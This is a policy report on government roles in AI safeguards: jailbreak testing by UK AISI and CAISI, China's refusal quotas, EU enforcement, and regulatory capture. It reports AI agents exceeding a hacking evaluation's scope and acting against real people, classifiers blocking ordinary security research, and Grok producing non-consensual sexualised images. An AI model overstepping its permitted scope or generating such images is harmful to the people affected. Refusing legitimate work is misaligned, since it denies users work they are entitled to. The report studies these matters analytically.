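Testing has shown that skilled outsiders with good access find flaws that developers have missed, and that developers fix many of them, but this does not establish whether officials should help build safeguards. To find out, a developer would have to build two versions of a classifier, one with government experts and one with private experts who had the same time and access. Testers who had worked on neither would then use fresh prompts to measure how often each version missed harmful content and how often it blocked harmless content. No such comparison appears to have been published.

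The GPT-5.6 tests come closest to a direct comparison between government and private experts. Four private organisations also attacked the safeguards, with much the same inside information as UK AISI. They started on 3 June and continued for more than a month. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch, but it doesn't say how many universal jailbreaks they found or how quickly, so their results can't be ranked against UK AISI's.

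The tests of Fable 5 also offer some evidence, though only weak evidence, that UK AISI's testers are better than those at Trajectory Labs, a private testing group. Trajectory Labs spent five days testing a model with an earlier version of the Fable safeguards. It got the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser but found no universal jailbreak. UK AISI got further in two days against the final version, but the two teams may have had different aims and access.

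If government experts are better than private ones at finding jailbreaks, the reason may have little to do with working for a government. The New York Times describes UK AISI's staff as drawn from universities and technology companies as well as the intelligence agencies. A private laboratory that hired the same people might find the same jailbreaks, but it would lack the secret knowledge that the NNSA brought to the nuclear classifier, and perhaps some freedom to deliver bad news. OpenAI's private testers have worked with it over many launches and presumably hope to be hired again. UK AISI has no contract to lose, though it depends on the company for access.

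It is hard to work out how much of the improvement in safeguards is due to government testers. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch. It also improved the model's biology filter in August, apparently without help from officials. Neither side has said what officials contributed to the classifier that Anthropic retrained in June.

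The case for government testing is strong. For nuclear weapons, there is also a plausible case for having officials help design the safeguards, since no private expert can lawfully offer a company everything the US National Nuclear Security Administration knows. The same may be true of parts of biology and chemistry where governments hold similar secrets. For hacking, there is so far no good evidence that a filter works better because officials helped decide what it blocks.

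### Objections and replies

Government bodies have few people for this work. UK AISI has about 100 employees. It pays at most £145,000 a year, except to senior leaders, and some of its staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. CAISI has far less money than UK AISI. Experts who help design safeguards will have less time to test them, and a developer that must wait for officials may release a good safeguard later.

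Co-design can use few government resources, however, if officials stick to what only they can supply. The NNSA had to write its list of indicators only once, and every developer could use it. Developers can also lend staff and computing power, as Anthropic promised to do in June. This eases the shortage but makes CAISI's testers more dependent on the company they are testing.

Another worry is that government bodies prioritise threats to national security and neglect the harms that users face more often. Davies's figures fit this concern, since UK AISI's testers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes to get other harmful content. The institute concentrates on hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. If its testers spend months on one safeguard, the developer has a reason to assign its best engineers to that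 safeguard too.

That doesn't prove government attention caused the gap. Developers have their own reasons to work harder at preventing a biological attack than an offensive joke, since the attack would do far more harm. UK AISI has also worked on fraud and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. But a government that wanted better protection against everyday harms would probably have to bring in other experts, such as consumer regulators or child-protection officials, because weapons specialists have no special knowledge of those harms.

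The tests can also go wrong. On 3 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) told OpenAI that AI models had exceeded the permitted scope of a hacking evaluation that began in July. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. AISI acknowledged that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations. It published an account of the incident and has since changed its security, though it says that work remains. The incident weakens the assumption that a model is safest with government testers, but private testers run similar risks, so it is mainly an argument for better containment.

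Legitimate researchers may have the most to lose from co-design. Officials can expect blame if a model helps with a disastrous attack but little if it refuses to help a security consultant, so they are likely to prefer a strict filter. Cautious developers already block some legitimate work. When Fable 5 returned in July, its classifiers blocked penetration testing and the search for flaws that companies pay outsiders to report, both ordinary security work. Anthropic said it would keep blocking such work until it could better restrict access to people it knew to be legitimate. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models, and the company admits that they get in the way of harmless users.

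Government testing can make overblocking worse if it measures only one kind of error. UK AISI's headline results record how long a safeguard resists attack, but not how many harmless requests it blocks. A developer can improve its next result by widening its filter, and the score will not reflect the harmless research requests that the wider filter blocks.

Expert knowledge can also make a filter narrower. The NNSA's indicators describe harmless conversations as well as dangerous ones, so that a student of reactor physics can still get an answer, and the agency checked whether the classifier flagged harmless conversations or missed dangerous ones. Not all officials favour strictness, since a model can refuse their own requests, as Claude did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI asked a group of cybersecurity advisers where its filters might obstruct defenders.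 They recommended keeping much authorised research available to everyone, as long as it involved the researcher's own systems, open-source software or a laboratory and produced only defensive results. Government experts could work with a similar group when they help decide what a filter should block.

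## How do China, the European Union and others set limits on what models may do?

In the United States, officials have influenced safeguards mainly through testing, private talks and the threat of a binding order, but no general federal rule lists what a commercial chatbot must refuse. China has such a list and sets the scores a model needs to pass. The European Union makes each leading developer write its own safety plan, which officials then judge. Other governments have acted only after a product hurt people, or have let an industry draft its own rules.

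| | Who writes the rule | Who tests | Who can withdraw the model | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | State bodies, with companies helping to draft | The provider or a firm it hires, and sometimes officials | The internet regulator and other authorities | The standard and a list of services that have filed |
| European Union | The developer, following a code by independent experts | The developer and outside evaluators; officials may run their own tests | The European Commission | The code and some summaries of developers' plans |
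| Grok and ChatGPT cases | The regulator names the harm or sets conditions; the company designs the fix | Regulators, journalists and researchers | Authorities that can block a site or stop data processing | Regulators' orders and companies' announcements |
| Australia | Industry groups, subject to the regulator's approval | The provider assesses its own risks | A court, after repeated breaches | The codes |
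| California | The state legislature | The law names no tester | A court could order changes if someone sues | The law and each company's suicide-prevention protocol |

### China's limits and pass marks

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and require, among other things, that generated content respect "socialist core values". A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which describes most popular chatbots, must also be filed or registered with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. A company with its own model completes a national filing. If it only builds an app on another company's filed model, it registers with a local office, as Digital Policy Alert explains.

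The system has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 filed services and 435 registered apps by the end of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps by 31 October 2026. Providers completed more national filings in the first ten months of 2026 (497) than in all of 2025 (446).

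A provider has to assess the safety of its service before it can file. The national standard for this assessment is GB/T 45654-2025, published in English translation as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks. Eight concern socialist core values, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, "harming the national image", pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The others cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

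The limits start with the training data. A provider may not use a source if a sample shows that more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". The provider then prepares a list of keywords for filtering and several banks of test questions, and measures how the model responds to the questions.

| Item | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords, updated weekly | None |
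| Questions that test the safety of answers | 2,000, updated monthly | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, in a sample of at least 1,000 questions |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, updated monthly | Refuses at least 95% of a sample of at least 300 |
| Questions the model should answer | 500, updated monthly | Refuses at most 5% of a sample of at least 300 |

These figures differ in force. Only the 90% pass mark appears in the main text of the standard, while the rest are in an appendix marked "for reference". The predecessor, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), had the same numbers in the body of the document, where the two refusal rates were firm requirements and the total of 10,000 keywords was only a recommendation. The letters GB/T mark the newer standard as recommended, not compulsory. But its introduction says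 that it supports filing and registration, so a provider that ignored it would presumably have trouble completing either process.

The cap on refusals is the most unusual part. The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a chatbot cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics. For example, it should refuse to write a leaflet calling for the overthrow of the government but should explain how the National People's Congress works. It can wrongly answer no more than 15 in a sample of 300 questions it should refuse, and wrongly refuse no more than 15 in a sample of 300 it should answer. The cap on refusals is an official limit on false positives, which UK AISI's headline measure lacks. This 5% limit is not comparable with the 0.05% of real traffic that Anthropic's weapons classifier refused, because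 all the questions in the Chinese bank touch on delicate subjects and most real traffic does not.

The 90% pass mark is also less lenient than it looks, because the questions are designed to provoke bad answers and the test scores the model's output before any filter removes or changes it. Users should see a far smaller share of bad answers than the test allows.

A weakness of the system is that the provider writes its own questions, so a company that wants an easy pass can ask its model to refuse things that any model would refuse. Under the 2024 document, the provider may also run the assessment itself, in which case senior managers sign the report, or hire a firm to do it. Officials have apparently guarded against easy passes by testing models themselves. The Financial Times reported in 2024, in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI*, that CAC officials were putting batches of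 questions to companies' models. Although the pass marks were published, an employee of one developer told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that passing took months.

Companies also help write the standard. The drafting organisations include Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, alongside universities, the national computer emergency response team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. These companies are helping the state write rules that also bind their competitors, whereas in the United States' nuclear-weapons project, officials helped a company write its own rules.

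Their influence may explain why the newer text is more flexible in places. The 2024 version told providers to take measures such as suspending users who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 version lets each provider choose the number, as long as it tells users. The standard's translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, question how far China can enforce the stricter measures because its AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

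Neither list of risks names hacking tools or biological weapons, the main concerns of the American and British testers. The 2024 document did tell providers to pay attention to malware, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that could deceive people or copy itself, but it set no test for any of them. China's most detailed numerical requirements cover political and social content. A US rule of that kind would conflict with the First Amendment, however precise it was.

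### Enforcement and the 2026 additions

The CAC can have a service taken down if it has not filed, particularly if the service is large or produces illegal content, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The guide also reports that the founder of the chatbot service Alien Chat faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content that its AI generated. In July 2026 the CAC announced that it had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information in the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly digest, *人工智能月刊* (2026). "Acted against" may cover anything from a warning to a shutdown, so the figure doesn't show how many products were shut down.

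China's main addition in 2026 was a set of rules for companion chatbots, which simulate a personality and offer continuing emotional contact. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the measures, which took effect on 15 July. Providers may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to anyone under 18, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other companion services. Providers must step in when a user seems likely to attempt suicide, and they may not encourage emotional dependence. After every two hours of continuous use, they must send a reminder to users who show signs of addiction.

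In China, the provider of a human-like AI service must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. The state can fine a provider at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when someone has been harmed, so its power to shut the service down matters much more. App stores must also check that a companion app has completed its assessment before listing it. One human-like service was among the 133 that completed national filing in September and October.

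According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which includes a clause on AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. In April, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for digital avatars.

Apps in China must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, so users can tell that a service has filed. The pass mark is public, but the regulator's notices do not include the safety assessments or test scores, so users cannot see how a particular chatbot did.

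### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets far fewer limits on what a model may tell its users. Since 2 August 2025 it has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of serious harm across the EU. A model is in this class by default if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act doesn't specify which safeguards are enough, so the EU arranged for a Code of Practice to give more detail.

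The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs of working groups. Around a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups took part. The experts published three drafts and delivered the final text on 10 July 2025. Model developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs, and campaign groups complained that this gave the industry an unfair advantage.

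Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show the AI Office that it has another adequate way to meet its duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer writes a framework covering at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of human control over the model; and large-scale manipulation. For each risk, it defines levels of danger and says which it will accept. It then tests the model, usually with outside evaluators as well, and chooses safeguards. The Code suggests options such as filters, refusal training and vetted access. The developer reports all this to the AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on sale, and must then report any serious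 incidents within days.

The state therefore never writes a list of forbidden questions or a minimum refusal rate. If a developer decides that its hacking classifier may miss 5% of harmful requests, it has to justify that figure, and officials can find the justification inadequate. This suits a field where the dangers change with each new model and developers know their own systems better than officials do. But it also lets the developer choose the standard officials will judge it by. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check those claims (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

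### The AI Office's powers

For the first year, the European Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require safeguards and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission says it prefers to start with private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and keep its formal powers in reserve.

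Article 93 of the *EU AI Act* contains the strongest of these powers. It lets the Commission "request" that a developer meet its general duties, reduce a serious risk that an official evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined. The Article expressly ties requests for new safeguards to an evaluation, but requires only that a withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, it might therefore make officials do more preparatory work to require a better filter than to take a model off the market. But EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, and a court would probably ask why a filter would not have been enough.

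Before making a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. A promise to retrain a classifier, for example, could become an enforceable obligation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this procedure to settlements in EU competition law. Anthropic made its promises to the US government in June 2026 under a less formal threat.

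So far the Commission has used only the mildest of its powers, which is to request information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that they went out on 1 September to more than 30 recipients. Mätzler's date seems more reliable because his firm represents developers in the EU and saw the process firsthand.

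The requests became more pointed after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to the two companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor people's use of their models. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews. In November the office asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since.

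The EU appears not to have ordered any safeguards or withdrawals, or imposed any fines, in response by early December. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, presumably because the models were running in the companies' own tests and the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. The AI Office also has few staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is enough to question a handful of leading developers, but probably not to test each new model as thoroughly as UK AISI has tested a few.

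### A direct ban on "nudification"

The EU no longer relies on developers' plans for one kind of output. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July, introduced the ban, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. A company that breaks one of the Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That percentage is more than twice the maximum for a poor safety plan.

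The two approaches suit different harms. Developers and officials can reasonably disagree about how much help with network security a model should give. But hardly anyone defends making nude images of a person without consent, so lawmakers could set that limit themselves. Sexualised images are also not among the four risks that every safety plan must cover.

The ban is easiest to apply to an app that exists only to undress people in pictures. It is harder to apply to a general image generator, which may be able to make such pictures whenever its filters fail. Somebody then has to decide how good the filters must be, so the ban still requires a threshold, which it seemed to avoid. European lawmakers had a recent example of this problem.

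### Grok's images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of women and children to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. Grok's developer, xAI, belonged to the same group as X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, roughly 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

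On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this merely made creating unlawful images a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following two days, and the British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user, paying or not. It also said it would block users from generating such images where they were illegal.

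In January the European Commission opened an investigation of X, the Australian eSafety Commissioner began looking into misuse of Grok, and the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over sexualised images of herself, according to Merits & Tree's digest for that month. In February a European privacy regulator started an inquiry and 61 data protection authorities issued a joint statement about AI-generated images, according to Merits & Tree. The Commission investigated X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because it could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

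The changes only partly worked. Reuters reported in February that Grok's public account on X no longer produced the images in large numbers, but that the chatbot still made them in private. Nine Reuters reporters had given Grok photographs of themselves or colleagues, all clothed, and asked for sexualised versions, often saying that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. The fall may not mean much, because the two sets of requests differed. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same requests.

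xAI had evidently restricted the place where everyone could see the images more than the model that made them. A regulator that asks a company to stop a scandal may get exactly that. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X said it had added safeguards, and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February. Reuters was still getting the images from Grok between those dates. Its reporters were in the United States and Britain, so users in Malaysia may have met stricter filters, but the public had no test result to show it.

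Simultaneous demands from several countries changed a product within about two weeks, faster than any code or statute could have. The demands worked best where officials could block the service and anyone could easily see its failure. A faulty safeguard against biological misuse would not cause the same public outcry, and regulators would have no simple test for it.

### Italy's conditions for ChatGPT

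On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models, had told people too little about it and did not check whether users were children. The order did not mention removing ChatGPT from the market, but OpenAI could not run the service without processing data, so it blocked access from Italy. Anthropic was in much the same position in June 2026.

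In April the Garante published what OpenAI had to do to get the order lifted. By the end of the month, OpenAI had to explain how it used data, give people a way to object and to have errors corrected or deleted, and ask Italian users to confirm their age. It had until 31 May to submit a plan for proper age checks and until 30 September to put them in place. OpenAI made the first changes, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

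OpenAI knew which conditions it had to meet and by when, and anyone could check whether it met them. In the Fable 5 case, the public had no list of conditions to check.

Published conditions did not guarantee a good result, however. The first age check was a question that a child could answer falsely. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for breaches that included inadequate age checks, and OpenAI said it would appeal. The case is also a better precedent for lifting an order than for designing a filter, because most of the conditions concerned personal data. Apart from the age check, which limited who could use ChatGPT, they did little to restrict what the model would do.

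### Australia's registered codes

Under Australia's Online Safety Act, industry associations draft codes for different kinds of online service and submit them to the eSafety Commissioner, an independent regulator. If she finds that a draft protects the community adequately, she registers it and it becomes binding on the whole sector, including companies that did not help write it. If she does not, she can write a binding standard herself, as she did for some services in 2024 after rejecting the industry's drafts.

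In September 2025 Australia's eSafety Commissioner registered codes that cover AI companion chatbots, among other services. The codes took effect on 9 March 2026 and aim to keep children from pornography, extreme violence and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A provider assesses how likely its chatbot is to produce such content. If the risk is high, it has to check users' ages or build in safeguards that keep the content from children. Breaking a code can lead to penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

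Under the Australian codes, as in the EU, the company chooses its method and the regulator can reject the result. But the Australian codes specify the content they cover, which leaves less room than in the EU to argue about what counts as a risk. The codes came largely from the industry, as did the White House Accord, but unlike the Accord they needed a regulator's approval and carry penalties.

The regulator can also question companies before anyone proves a breach. In October 2025 the commissioner sent legal notices to four companion-chatbot companies, including Character.AI, requiring them to explain how they protected children. Industry codes tend to reflect what their authors already do, so such answers can help the regulator judge whether a code requires anything new.

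### California's law on companion chatbots

California set its limits by statute, in Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user, but not ordinary customer-service bots.

An operator must make clear that its chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. To run a companion chatbot, it must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service, and it must publish the details. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the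 state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services.

The law relies on lawsuits rather than a required refusal rate or a testing body. Someone injured by a violation can sue for an order to stop it and for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. A court will then have to decide whether the company's measures were "reasonable". This is less predictable for companies than China's pass marks, but a judge can consider an actual conversation with a child, which a bank of 500 questions may not resemble.

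The duties towards minors also depend on what the operator knows, so a company that never learns its users' ages may have fewer duties to them. China's rules on AI companions avoid this problem by requiring providers to identify children, but this means more surveillance of everyone else.

On the day he signed the bill, Newsom vetoed a stricter one. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He argued that this could amount to a total ban on minors' use. He was probably right, because few developers could have promised to meet that standard when testers still often get past the best safeguards.

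## What goes wrong when the body that helps write the limits can also order a withdrawal?

California's legislature wrote the state's chatbot rules, and judges decide whether a company has broken them. In the Fable 5 case, the federal government kept similar jobs within one department. CAISI, which Anthropic says tested the model's safeguards, and BIS, which administers export controls, both answered to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He imposed the controls and later lifted them. If Anthropic had rejected a suggestion from CAISI's testers that June, it would have been disagreeing with colleagues of the officials who were keeping its model offline.

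### One department with several jobs

Commerce also promotes the AI industry. In 2025 the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that CAISI would be the industry's main contact in government and work with BIS. CAISI would also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* places the department at the centre of the administration's plans for AI trade and exports. Commerce therefore helps sell American AI abroad, tests it, advises the companies that make it and can bar foreigners from using it.

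Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI apparently tested the model days before it went offline and that the centre's director at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on its abilities, but that this work had little effect on the decision. It attributes the order to a contest for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Lutnick appears to have had less influence. If so, the problem in June was that the people with the power to withdraw models paid little attention to the testers, not that the testers abused such a power.

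The testers have since moved somewhat further from BIS but closer to the president's political staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to its heads of science policy and cyber policy. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce. In November, two former officials described an informal version of the arrangement in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

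### Pressure before release, delay after it

Combining the roles can distort decisions in two opposite ways. Some invented numbers show how.

Suppose that officials testing an unreleased model suggest a restriction that would do nothing for safety and would cost the developer $20 million in lost sales. The developer expects a withdrawal to cost it $500 million. If it thinks there is more than a 4% chance that refusing would lead to a withdrawal, the expected cost of refusing is more than $20 million (4% of $500 million), so it will accept the restriction even though no one is safer as a result.

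The developer's decision depends on how much it thinks a refusal would raise the risk of withdrawal. If the testers had no connection with anyone who could withdraw the model, a refusal might add only half a percentage point, and the developer would turn down any useless restriction that cost more than $2.5 million. If a refusal added 10 percentage points, it would accept a useless restriction costing as much as $50 million. This can happen without any threat from the officials, who may have meant their suggestion as a technical idea to discuss and may never learn that the company thought it was pointless. The developer also counts only its own losses, which leaves out the harm to researchers if the restriction blocks their harmless requests.

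Officials have given developers reason to think a withdrawal order is a real possibility. At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next leading developer to come forward. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, replied that developers who stay outside the process in Executive Order 14409 know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models, as S&P Global reported. The threat is more credible because one department can carry it out alone. Kessler explained that an "is informed" letter does not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

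After release, the pressure is instead to leave a model on sale, because an agency that approved its safeguards or helped build them would be admitting a mistake by withdrawing it. Suppose a withdrawal would cause its users and maker a loss of 100 units. Officials should then withdraw the model once the harm they expect from leaving it on sale exceeds 100. An agency that counts its own embarrassment as a further loss of 40 will wait until the expected harm reaches 140. Between 100 and 140, the model stays on sale even though the public would be better off without it.

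These biases don't cancel out, because a useless filter does nothing about the harm that the agency is later slow to deal with. Officials may even take the company's compliance as a sign that the model is safe.

Agencies can also act too early. If officials expect to be blamed for any disaster and weigh that blame at 60, they will withdraw the model once the expected harm exceeds 80 rather than 100, because the harm plus 60 is then greater than 100 plus the 40 for embarrassment. Whether an agency acts too early or too late depends on whether it worries more about blame for a disaster or about embarrassment.

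The June order is a poor example of delay, because it came only three days after a launch that the government had reportedly approved. Perhaps the people who pushed for the order had done none of the testing, so they had no mistake of their own to admit. The classifier that Anthropic trained to get the model back would be a better test. If someone found a serious way past it, Commerce would have to decide whether to act against a filter that it had accepted and may have helped design.

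The same classifier looks more like a concession to pressure. Anthropic trained it to block help that the company considered routine, then let Fable 5.1 give much of that help again within months. A company that had agreed to a restriction it considered unnecessary would behave this way. But the administration believed that the Amazon researchers' technique could unlock far more dangerous abilities, and on that view the restriction was justified even though it blocked routine help. Anthropic may also have had better safeguards by the time it loosened the classifier.

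### Blame and legal cover

When a company and an agency settle a restriction together, each can point to the other if the restriction fails. Something similar has already happened inside the government, when members of Congress asked about the risk evaluation behind the June order and Kessler pointed to CAISI. If Transformer is right that CAISI's evaluations had little influence, nobody has explained whose judgement influenced the order.

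A developer might also use the government's part in a safeguard as a defence in court. Under US law, official approval protects manufacturers in some cases but not others. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The manufacturer argued that the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval of the drug's warning label barred her claim, but the Supreme Court let it proceed. A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the court had blocked similar claims over a heart catheter because a statute protects manufacturers of medical devices that have passed the FDA's most thorough review.

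No such statute covers chatbots. The closest defence for co-design may come from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a military helicopter. A supplier of military equipment can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers it knew about that the government did not. A court might well refuse to extend this rule from military equipment to a filter for a public chatbot. But if it did, a developer would benefit from getting officials to specify the filter in detail. A company that had only let CAISI test its product could hardly claim that the government designed it.

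Even if an agency's approval is not a complete defence, a jury might treat it as a sign that the developer took reasonable care. This gives the developer another reason to accept a useless restriction. If the developer values the legal protection at $10 million, the net cost of the restriction in the earlier example falls to $10 million, and the developer will agree to it once refusing carries more than a 2% chance of withdrawal.

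### Capture through shared staff and computing

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, lists the usual routes: companies lobby, hire former regulators and shape the wording of rules. Close technical work adds other routes. In June, for example, Anthropic promised engineers and computing power to government testers. Anthropic also reports that it had spent ten weeks working with the White House, the Treasury, Commerce and security agencies as they developed the approach in Executive Order 14409. The company was helping to shape a policy that would apply to it and its rivals.

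A company's engineers and computers are valuable to a centre as small as CAISI. In an earlier account of its work with CAISI and UK AISI, Anthropic argued that such partnerships work best when the technical teams cooperate closely, and the flaws those teams found in 2025 support that claim. But testers who rely on a company's engineers to explain its system may also adopt the engineers' view of which flaws matter. If the company also supplies the computing power, testers may hesitate to report a finding that could end the arrangement.

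Mehta's proposal for overseeing the AI systems that companies use internally multiplies each tester's hours by a score for independence and a score for access, which gives a way to weigh one against the other. Full access to a model's internals counts as 1 and ordinary outside use as 0.2, though Mehta stresses that these values are placeholders. If testers with full access depend heavily on the company and score only 0.5 for independence, a thousand hours of their work would count as 500, compared with 200 for completely independent testers with ordinary access. On these figures, giving up some independence for full access is worthwhile as long as the independence score stays above 0.2.

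There is too little public evidence to tell whether companies have captured CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers praised its safeguards, but an honest tester would also have praised them if they were strong. Transformer notes that the documents published with GPT-5.6 and with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. But CAISI has a much smaller staff than UK AISI and may report what it finds privately.

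### When the regulator is the threat

Mehta also describes the inverse of capture, in which a regulator with great power over AI developers misuses it. The regulator could use safety reports to spy on developers' capabilities, force them to cooperate with intelligence services, demand backdoors into their products or punish companies that fall out of political favour. Making the reporting system voluntary doesn't remove the danger, because a later and more hostile government could make it compulsory.

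Anthropic's promise to report significant jailbreaks shows how the government could misuse its leverage. The reports help officials check the company's repairs, but they could also give an intelligence agency early notice of techniques that still work on other companies' models. The NSA, which decides which models count as covered frontier models, also breaks into foreign networks. Nobody has shown that an agency has used a jailbreak report this way.

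The government also depends on the models it oversees. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system US forces rely on, or materially change it without approval. Officials who want fewer limits on the military's version of a model could threaten to withdraw the public version unless the company agrees.

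There is better evidence that politics has affected how the administration treats developers and the bodies that test them. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director, which Transformer attributes partly to hostility towards Anthropic. Fall, his successor, resigned in July. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick asking the department to justify both departures, which he called dismissals. In the Pentagon case, a federal judge in California found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, though an appeals court in Washington later upheld a related measure. None of this proves that the June order was retaliation, which Sacks denies. But it makes retaliation easier for other developers to believe, so when officials make a suggestion,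 those developers will see a greater chance of being ordered to withdraw a model.

Capture and coercion can occur in the same relationship, although they may seem to require opposite remedies because capture makes a regulator too weak and coercion makes it too strong. A company might accept a restriction that officials want, and in return officials might overlook a flaw or make life harder for its rivals. Such a deal harms people who have no part in it, such as blocked users, potential victims and smaller developers.

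### Favouritism among competitors

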